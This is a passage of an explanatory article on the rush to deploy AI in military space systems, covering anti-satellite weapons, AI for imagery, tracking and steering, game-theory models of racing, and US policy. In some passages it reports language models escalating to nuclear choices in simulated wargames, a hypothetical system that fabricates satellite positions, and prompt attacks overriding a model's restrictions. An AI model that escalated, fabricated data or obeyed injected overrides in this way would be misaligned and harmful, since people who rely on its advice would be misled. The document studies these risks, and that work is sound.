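# Great-power competition and the rush to deploy military and dual-use AI in space

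## What AI does in military and dual-use space systems

Military space systems are the satellites that armed forces use to watch, warn, communicate and navigate, along with the ground stations and radio links that run them. Many of these satellites also serve banks and phone networks. The United States, China and Russia are all adding satellites and developing ways to attack each other's. Armed forces have begun to hand some of the work to artificial intelligence (AI), software that can, for example, recognise an aircraft in a photograph or predict where another satellite is heading. Most public knowledge of this software concerns American programmes, because US agencies and contractors disclose far more about theirs than Chinese or Russian ones do.

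### What satellites do for armed forces

Imaging satellites photograph bases, ships and troops, or map them by radar through cloud and darkness. Early-warning satellites detect missile launches, usually by the heat of the rocket. Communications satellites carry orders and drone video across oceans, and navigation satellites such as the American GPS let vehicles and weapons work out where they are. Nuclear command uses several of these at once, since leaders need warning of an attack and then a way to reach their forces. *Space Power*, a book chapter from Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives a Cold War example in which an American submarine could stay hidden until moments before launch, then correct its targeting data with a GPS signal.

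This reliance makes satellites a target, because a handful of them may support thousands of weapons. An opponent who cannot match the weapons can attack the satellites instead. Chinese military writers drew this lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Hoover Institution chapter. US forces in that war used satellites to aim precision weapons and navigate the Iraqi desert. Russia took a similar approach in February 2022, when it disrupted Ukrainian communications with a cyberattack on the ground equipment of the satellite company Viasat. The network was working again within three days.

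A satellite's vulnerability depends partly on its altitude. Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km. From there they can image the ground in fine detail, but they pass over any one place quickly, so steady coverage takes many of them. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, circles the Earth once a day and so stays above one point on the equator, which suits missile warning and long-distance communications. Jamming or dazzling a satellite at that distance takes much more power, but satellites there tend to be large, expensive and slow to respond.

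### Weapons against satellites

An anti-satellite weapon is any means of disrupting, disabling or destroying a satellite. The Secure World Foundation, a private body that works on the sustainable use of space, sorts these weapons into five kinds.

- Direct-ascent missiles climb from the ground or an aircraft and strike without entering orbit. China destroyed one of its own dead weather satellites this way in 2007, and Russia hit an old Soviet one in November 2021.
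- Co-orbital weapons are spacecraft themselves. They enter orbit, approach the target, and then ram it, seize it or fire something at it.
- Electronic weapons jam a signal by drowning it in noise, or spoof it by sending a false one in its place.
- Directed-energy weapons, mostly lasers, dazzle or damage a satellite's sensors. Russia has given its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions, where it can blind satellites that might see the missiles move.
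- Cyberattacks go after the computers on the satellite or on the ground, as in the Viasat case.

The Chinese and Russian examples of missiles and lasers come from the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, dated July 2026, which describes only America's rivals. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) also covers American capabilities. The United States deploys jammers around the world that can block signals going up to geostationary communications satellites, and it has shown that its missile-defence interceptors can hit a satellite in low orbit.

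Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts thirteen countries that are developing counterspace weapons. In war, they have used only the kinds that leave the satellite intact. Destructive tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

Some spacecraft fit none of the five kinds until somebody misuses them. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched a satellite with a flexible robotic arm, meant to demonstrate refuelling, repair and debris removal. Such an arm can also grab a working satellite and disable it. In 2022 China's SJ-21 satellite towed a dead navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit, which removed a piece of debris but also showed that SJ-21 could move someone else's satellite. Such technology is usually called "dual-use" because it serves both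 civilian and military purposes, or both harmless and hostile ones. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), instead calls the robotic arm "dual-purpose" and keeps "dual-use" for things like GPS that soldiers and civilians share.

Outsiders can rarely tell what a satellite's owner intends. The Secure World Foundation found no proof that China's practice in approaching other satellites was for weapons rather than intelligence or another purpose, and noted that the United States has tested similar techniques for inspection and servicing.

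### Kinds of software and levels of control

"AI" covers three different things here. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which an engineer writes down what the machine should do, such as sound an alarm if the battery temperature passes a set figure. It is predictable, but it misses whatever the engineer did not foresee. The second, machine learning, finds its own patterns in examples. The Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that advises the US government on space, has built a machine-learning prototype that watches a whole constellation for unusual behaviour, whereas older tools flag a reading only when it crosses a fixed threshold. A learned system can catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but its answers are probabilistic, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular one.

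Agents built on large language models are the newest kind of AI in these systems. They take requests in ordinary language, use other programs and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega wrote in June 2025 that nobody had yet explored generative AI, which includes these models, for managing military space operations, but that is out of date. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026) reported that by March 2026 many of the newest tools in a Space Force software laboratory relied on language models. *Agentic AI* (Armagno and Crider, 2026), an opinion piece, goes further and argues for agents that draw up courses of action and execute them at machine speed, though it describes a hope more than a working system.

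Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions without a human command for each one. It does not depend on how sophisticated the software is, since a simple rule can fire a thruster unsupervised and a sophisticated model may only give advice. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop the machine, and a human "off the loop" does not supervise it. The usual argument for reducing human control is that there is too little time for it. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point out that a weapon heading for a satellite in low orbit may leave only minutes to respond, and that waiting for instructions from the ground could mean losing the satellite.

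### Reading imagery

The most mature military use of AI in this field is sorting images, because satellites collect far more of them than people can look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its satellite images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites that estimate and describes the Pentagon's response. Software takes in satellite or drone images, finds objects that resemble those in its training set, and draws a labelled box around each, and analysts then check the labels. Under a contract that Maxar (2025) announced, the outputs are classes of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, with counts and trends for each site.

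Two American systems share the name Maven. NGA Maven analyses images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, while Maven Smart System combines those results with many other sources on one map (Breaking Defense, 2025). In Maven Smart System, a user can pick a target that the software has detected. The software then ranks the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user decides whether to order the attack.

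The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used the system to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. These figures measure output, not how often the labels were wrong. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page reports that its models' accuracy meets or exceeds human performance, but this is the agency's assessment of its own models.

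Natural conditions or enemy action can cause AI errors. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega imagine a surveillance network in which unusual weather causes a strange reflection that the software labels a large troop incursion. Within seconds, the system raises its alert level and prompts defensive preparations. The incident is hypothetical, but researchers have shown that changes too small for the eye to notice can make a well-trained classifier mislabel an image.

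### Tracking objects and spotting odd behaviour

Radars and telescopes continually measure the positions of objects in orbit. Tracking software matches each measurement to a known object, works out its orbit and warns of possible collisions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools*, a team at the research organisation RAND built working machine-learning tools for this job that could be used until a delayed modernisation programme arrives.

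Judging behaviour is harder, and distance alone is weak evidence, because two satellites close together may be part of one country's test of its own craft. Clayton Swope, an analyst speaking in CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), worries more about a satellite that matches the orbital plane of a foreign one, since it then needs little fuel to reach the other and an ordinary broadband or imaging satellite would not need to be there. Radio activity can also reveal an unusual satellite. Axios' *New AI system hunts for satellites behaving oddly in space* (2024) describes software from the company Slingshot that looks for satellites that behave differently from the rest of their constellation, such as a spy satellite that communicates only with a few ground stations in friendly countries.

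The software produces a flag for a human to examine. The Space Force wants it to do more. Maj. Sean Allen, who ran the laboratory in Erwin's report, wants software to separate normal manoeuvres from hostile intent, which would speed up predictions "10x or 100x". But the sensors record motion, and intent has to be guessed from it. In 2025 two Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit made repeated close approaches, and one engine burn used roughly six years' worth of fuel. Any competent detector would have flagged this, but the most likely explanation is a refuelling experiment.

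### Steering satellites

Spacecraft have steered themselves, in a limited way, since NASA's experimental Deep Space 1 in 1998. The software uses the satellite's position, its fuel and power, and the paths of nearby objects to command the thrusters. The European Space Agency has been developing a machine-learning system for avoiding debris that would begin by advising operators and might later send the commands itself.

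Military versions are meant to do more than avoid collisions. A paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examines onboard agents that would manage encounters with other satellites, including close-approach operations, in which one spacecraft deliberately manoeuvres near another. It also recommends that policymakers define how much autonomy to allow in orbit. The companies Sedaro and Shield AI are training AI pilots in simulation, and the trade publication Payload reports that they eventually want satellites to evaluate and carry out manoeuvres without contact with the ground. People are most likely to have no part in the decision in this use of AI in space, because a satellite may have to move while it is out of contact with its operators. A mistake could also cause physical damage. In another of Bratu and Azcárate Ortega's hypothetical cases,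 a faulty system steers away from debris that poses no danger and hits a working satellite.

### Detecting and following missiles

Software must distinguish a missile launch from fires, sunlight and other clutter in infrared sensor readings, then estimate the missile's path. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps* describes a modest approach, a "virtual operator" that would set aside low-priority alerts so the crew can focus on important ones. A person still judges the remaining alerts, but if the filter wrongly discards a real launch, a human in the loop further along may never learn of it.

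The same article mentions an algorithm that detects rocket launches within minutes in data from ordinary weather satellites. Its inventor, Greg Furlich of the University of Colorado Boulder, used this data because the military's own launch alerts are too secret to share with start-ups.

### Recommending or choosing a response

In battle management, people and software use sensor data to decide which weapon engages which target. In space the response may be milder, such as moving the satellite, switching to another frequency or jamming the attacker. Battle management combines the results of all the other jobs with the state of one's own forces to produce a list of options or, with enough autonomy, an order. The Space Force is building a battle management suite called Kronos, and in 2026 it moved Allen's laboratory under that programme to get commercial software into use faster. Once the tools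 recognise threatening behaviour, they could begin to recommend courses of action. The laboratory has since entered what Aerospace America reports as a "strategic pause", after its last group of companies finished in March. The planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, would need the same kind of software to work much faster.

AI advice can do harm even when humans make every decision. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a scenario in which a generative system malfunctions and fabricates satellite positions. Officers believe it and move a key satellite, which cuts a link to an early-warning system during a real missile launch. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega worry about people who depend on such tools without understanding them, and about attackers who feed the model instructions that override its restrictions.

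### What makes orbit a hard place for AI

Much of this software runs on ordinary computers on the ground, so the physical limits of space hardly affect it. Those limits matter for software that has to run on the satellite itself, especially the software that steers it.

Radiation and a shortage of electrical power limit the AI that can run in orbit. Charged particles can corrupt a chip's memory or damage its circuits, and the processors that advanced AI needs do not yet tolerate enough radiation to be reliable in orbit, according to Bratu and Azcárate Ortega. Companies still fly commercial chips, but small ones. A payload launched in August 2025, which Kratos' *AI-Enabled Autonomous Mission Operations* cites as a sign of progress, carried an Nvidia module with 256 processing cores, compared with well over ten thousand on a single data-centre chip. Any processor in orbit will be "several generations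 behind" the best on Earth, Phillip Cunio of George Mason University says in Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*.

A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station in minutes, and between passes it may be working from old information. These gaps in contact are usually a bigger problem than signal delay, which is only about an eighth of a second each way even for geostationary orbit. The gaps are a reason to let the satellite make decisions onboard, but old information also makes those decisions harder to trust.

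Scarce training data affects software on the ground just as much. Hostile acts in orbit are rare, and governments keep much of what they know about them secret. Slingshot therefore simulated 60 years of constellation data and planted bad actors in it for the software to find. It then tried the system on real satellites. That test can show that the software finds unusual behaviour, but it gives little evidence that the software recognises an attack. The missile-warning developers also use synthetic data in place of secret reports. A detector trained on simulated attacks may miss tactics that its developers did not think of.

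Satellites are almost impossible to repair in orbit. Engineers can upload new software, but they cannot replace a processor, and even refuelling in geostationary orbit seems to have first happened only in 2025. CSET therefore advises the Space Force to buy satellites with enough onboard computing power and room for upgrades, because later, larger models will have to run on the hardware already on board.

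## Why rivals may deploy AI before it is ready

Several theories of rivalry suggest that armed forces may field AI in space too early, even though they know that orbit is a difficult environment for it and they want equipment that works. In each theory, this can happen without a reckless leader, because sensible people make things worse when they fear what a rival will do.

### The security dilemma as a game

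A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and prompt it to respond. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

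Suppose two rival countries are each building software to protect their satellites. Each can finish testing its software before fielding it ("wait") or field it early ("rush"). The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with country A's number first. If each country most wants to be the only one to rush, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
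| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets 4 instead of 3 by rushing if B waits, and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes, so A does better by rushing whatever B does. B reasons the same way. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

In a stag hunt, each country most prefers that both wait. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

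| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rushing is now better for A only if B rushes too. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will wait. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and not just rankings, waiting gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p), and rushing gives 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore wait if p is above one half. The threshold is higher if being the only one to wait is worse. If that outcome is worth −2 instead of 1, A should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that B will too.

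Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what the other side does. In space, spare satellites and backups on the ground would make it safer to wait, since a country that can lose a few satellites and still fight has less need of untested software to protect them.

In a stag hunt, reassurance is mostly enough, because A has no reason to rush if it can check that B is still testing. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing this doesn't help, because A gains by rushing while B waits. An agreement then needs a penalty for cheating, or a long relationship in which cheating now would mean losing cooperation later. Jervis notes that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt.

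*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a "trust dilemma". A rival might go to war to stop the project, the builders might lose control of the system, and those who did control it could overpower democracy at home. A government that believed this would prefer that nobody raced. The argument only partly applies to military space. An unreliable program for sorting satellite tracks threatens nobody's survival, and a general may well think a head start is worth the errors, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Software that feeds nuclear warning is closer to the stag hunt, because one side's mistake could destroy both. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which would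 be much harder with satellite software that a company also sells to broadband operators.

Officials reason in this way, and they sometimes leave out the best option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both did, Britain would have wasted a good deal of money but would otherwise be no worse off. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

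### When defence looks like attack

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Combining these two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still find security |
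| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, get some warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for attack, and agree to ban those weapons. Diplomats between the world wars tried to define the difference and mostly failed. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that many cases are clear even if the boundary is blurred. Jervis largely agrees with Simon, and counts fortresses and systems that warn of an attack as defensive, and weapons that rely on surprise as almost always offensive.

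Many space systems are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, including robotic arms for refuelling and missile-defence interceptors that can also hit satellites. When two countries keep the peace by threatening each other's cities with nuclear weapons, defending one side's cities looks like preparation for an attack, so Jervis classes city defences as offensive in that setting.

AI makes it even harder to tell offensive systems from defensive ones. A spy satellite can photograph a fortress or count missile silos, but it cannot show what a program will do in a crisis. Software that predicts another satellite's path to help one's own avoid it would be just as useful for intercepting it, and an update could change a spacecraft's job without any visible sign. Large geostationary satellites look exposed, so they seem to fit Jervis's worst case, in which attack has the advantage and is hard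 to distinguish from defense. Large groups of small, replaceable satellites are less tempting targets, so it is less clear whether they fit it too.

### A model of skimping on safety

Jervis's theory explains why rivals hurry, but not how much safety they would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice. The model describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI and was not designed for satellites or weapons.

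Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. When µ is high, skill matters much more than skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

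In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, it has added to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

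Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, in which each team knows its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. The overall chance of disaster is:

- With no information: 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and otherwise 0.
- When teams know only their own capability: writing k for en − e + 1, it is 1 − (µ × n)/[(n + 1)k] if µ is less than k, and otherwise kⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ].
- When all capabilities are public: 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is less than e, and otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ].

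With two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 1/2 if they have no information, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each learns its own capability, the chance rises to 1 − 2/(3 × 2), or 67%. The table shows some variations.

| Case | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
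| Two rivals, skill matters more (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two rivals, less enmity (µ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three rivals, µ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity reduces the danger in every column, and here a third rival increases it. Surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak does have a reason, as does a leader who can see that the runner-up is close behind. But the third row shows that making everything public is not always more dangerous than private knowledge.

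This is consistent with the stag hunt, where checking on a rival helps because it shows whether the rival is being careful. The model is instead about knowing how capable the rival is. An intelligence report that China's satellite software is nearly as good as America's could make both sides hurry, while credible evidence that China tests its software for two years before using it might reduce the pressure to rush.

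The model's general pattern applies to military space. Cutting corners is most tempting when it saves a lot of time, when the rivals hate each other, and when the race is close. The model's percentages don't apply, because it assumes a single race with one winner that settles everything, while countries field satellite software piece by piece and go on competing. Most failures would also hurt mainly the country that owned the faulty system.

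### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a more immediate danger, now called crisis instability, in which each side gains by striking first once war looks likely. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps only out of fear of him. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could frighten each other into war this way. He treated the question more fully in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

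In an example from Schelling (1980), peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides prefer peace. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the other side will attack through madness or by accident. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the chance is 60%, holding back is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 50%.

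Schelling found, apparently to his own surprise, that worrying about what the other side thinks you think does not create a spiral here. If both players can see these basic risks, either the risks are large enough to make someone attack at once, or nobody has anything further to fear.

A spiral can develop when rivals depend on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A country that feels threatened will react on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. This makes its rival less safe, so the rival makes its own system more sensitive. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both can end up worse off than if they had both chosen less sensitive settings.

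This part of Schelling's analysis, now more than sixty years old, applies closely to AI. A program that labels an infrared signal as a missile, or a satellite's approach as hostile, has a threshold that somebody chose. Schelling noted that rivals could hardly police an agreement about such settings, because they depend on criteria for future decisions, such as how long to wait to be sure. He also warned that some technical improvements could backfire. If better equipment makes real attacks easier to detect, its owner may make it so sensitive that false alarms also increase.

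The need to act quickly adds to the pressure to deploy AI before it is ready, because waiting to be sure takes time. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked what America should do if a rival's machines made decisions faster than Americans could, even if the decisions were bad. The pressure is already strong in missile defence, where the Pentagon is looking for AI that can make sense of a confusing attack, as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. Stock markets illustrate some of what can go wrong, since trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no regulator can halt two armies in the same way.

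Fast software could also give officers more time to think. If a program sorts the sensor data in two seconds instead of two minutes, the officer in charge gains nearly two minutes. But a rival may use the same software to act sooner, which could take away that extra time.

Some AI could even raise the chance of an attack that nobody rationally chose, the first quantity in Schelling's example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national leaders in a simulated world. All of them escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are long out of date, but a 2025 study of twelve newer ones found similar behaviour. Both studies were simulations, and playing a national leader is very different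 from advising a satellite operator. The results are still a reason to test language models for this behaviour before using them to recommend responses.

Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted as Schelling (2005), that cooperating with an enemy against surprise attack can be part of a sound military policy, so a country need not choose between defending itself and calming its rival. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he even suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

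### Do arms races lead to war?

These models show what could happen if their assumptions hold. Political scientists have studied history to find out whether arms races, in which rivals build up weapons largely in response to one another, end in war.

Michael Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation" is the usual starting point for studying whether arms races lead to war. He counted a case as an arms race when two comparable rivals both raised military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. Disputes between great powers that followed such a race turned into war far more often than other disputes did. Critics objected that he entered a world war in the data as many separate pairs of countries. When Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with different measures, the link largely disappeared. Later studies compared countries that were already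 long-standing rivals. Katzke and Futerman rely on one of these, by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), for their claim that arms races can cause conflict. They suggest that a state losing the race may attack to disrupt its rival's programme before it is too late.

The main difficulty in showing that arms races cause wars is that countries arm when they expect to fight. An arms race may therefore come before a war without having caused it. Rider, Findley and Diehl raise this problem in the title of their 2011 paper on arms races and rivalry, "Just Part of the Game?" The statistics are reason for some worry about a rapid build-up of satellites and interceptors, but they are not direct evidence about AI, because spending figures do not record whether anyone tested the software.

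### Is there an "AI arms race"?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that the phrase "AI arms race" is wrong because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile. Military spending on AI was also far too small to meet Wallace's test. One estimate for the 2020 fiscal year put American defence research on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now old, and much has changed since. The point about definitions still holds, and it matters in space, where two countries can run an arms race in interceptors or anti-satellite weapons and put AI into them without running a separate race in AI.

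Others object to the word "race" more than to "arms". The leader changes depending on whether one counts researchers, research budgets or deployed systems, and CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that a clever choice of statistics can support any story. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. They also think leads tend not to last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

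Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race creates the security dilemma it is supposed to describe, since each country takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real. In the stag hunt, such talk lowers p, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will wait. An official American commission predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI with less rigorous testing than the United States. The prediction may be right, but it similarly gives Pentagon officials who believe it one less reason to wait.

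Scharre still expects rivalry to create two dangers. One is a contest in speed, which could push people out of decisions. The other is a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces skip tests to field systems sooner. His best example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and no foreign rival was building a competing Osprey. Armed forces evidently skip tests even without a race, so a rushed AI system would not by itself prove that rivalry was the cause.

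Even a slow bureaucracy can act hastily. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

### What officials say about speed and risk

American policy has moved towards speed. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, ordered a testing framework for AI that would include live monitoring and measures of an algorithm's confidence. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, secretary of the renamed Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment, which usually means that an AI system does what people want.

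Several of the memorandum's orders put this into practice:

- The newest commercial AI models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for buying them.
- The seven leading projects must report each month on how fast they deploy. One of them develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
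- Exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

The memorandum also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". The same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees at least some testing rules as the obstacle, although a more generous reading is that he wants tests done faster. He also treats "the AI arms race" as an established fact.

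Under the orders, a programme manager who wants three more months of tests must now explain the delay, and the monthly figures measure speed, not errors. Thirty days is also a short time to learn how a new language model behaves when an enemy feeds it false data. None of this proves that the department has fielded a dangerous system.

The Department of War strategy covers every service, including the Space Force, where the tracking laboratory showed the same impatience in wanting software to speed up predictions a hundredfold. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink, who is also responsible for the Space Force, said that the two services must defeat fast-changing, AI-enabled threats while working with a budget process built for a different pace, according to the U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). Some changes will take longer than a software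 release, though. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force commanders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with AI agents.

Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentized" war, in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. Some imagine a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions. Scharre traces the idea partly to a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar". This academic hypothesis is weak evidence of what China's armed forces will field, and no evidence of how carefully they test. Because China discloses much less than the United States, American planners have to guess how much risk it will accept, and cautious planners tend to assume it will accept a lot.

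### The danger of falling behind

Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI. On this view, slowness is itself a safety problem, because soldiers die and satellites fail when the other side has better tools. The software also improves through use, and a laboratory cannot reproduce everything operators will encounter.

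History gives this view some support. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7% in Russia, and military power grew with wealth. The fear of being second has also long influenced weapons policy. When Americans argued over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme said that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got it first. Their opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Jervis uses this dispute to show that a country's decision to rush depends heavily on what it thinks it would lose by being late.

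But the industrial example concerns decades of adoption across a whole economy. It supports investing in AI, training people to use it and buying satellites that can run it, but it is a poor argument for skipping the last few months of tests on a particular system. If Arbel and Tokson are right that software leads fade within months, a short delay does little harm. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to acquire. Military space depends on both software and hardware. A country that neglects rockets and satellites may need many years to catch up, but fielding a tracking program six months late probably won't set it back that far.

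Being first to deploy AI can also harm a military if the system is not ready. A system that fails in battle gives no advantage, and one that only seems to work may be worse, because commanders will take risks when they rely on it. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute writes that states tend to believe advanced technology lets them control escalation. He borrows the phrase "false sense of supremacy" to describe this belief, which he thinks leads to more aggressive behaviour.

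The case for deploying AI quickly is strongest where errors do little harm and are easy to correct. An image-sorting tool can go into use early and be improved over time if an analyst checks its output. The case is much weaker for software that steers a satellite close to a foreign one, or that selects which missile warnings an officer sees, because its first serious error may come during a crisis.

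## Sputnik, the missile gap and the first space treaties

Between 1957 and 1961, the United States hurried to close a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Declassified records show what American officials believed in each of those years and what missiles the Soviet Union actually had.

### The forecasts and the real number

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It was about the size of a basketball and did little except broadcast a beep, as the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* recounts. But a version of the same missile had carried it into orbit, which showed that the Soviet Union could also reach an American city.

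That December, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy, traces the number to an earlier mistake. The Air Force had expected the Soviets to have 500 long-range bombers, partly because it assumed that a Moscow factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes and saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 or 25, which showed that the factory built them in batches of five. When the bomber forecast collapsed, at about the time Sputnik was launched, Air Force analysts applied the figure of 500 to missiles instead.

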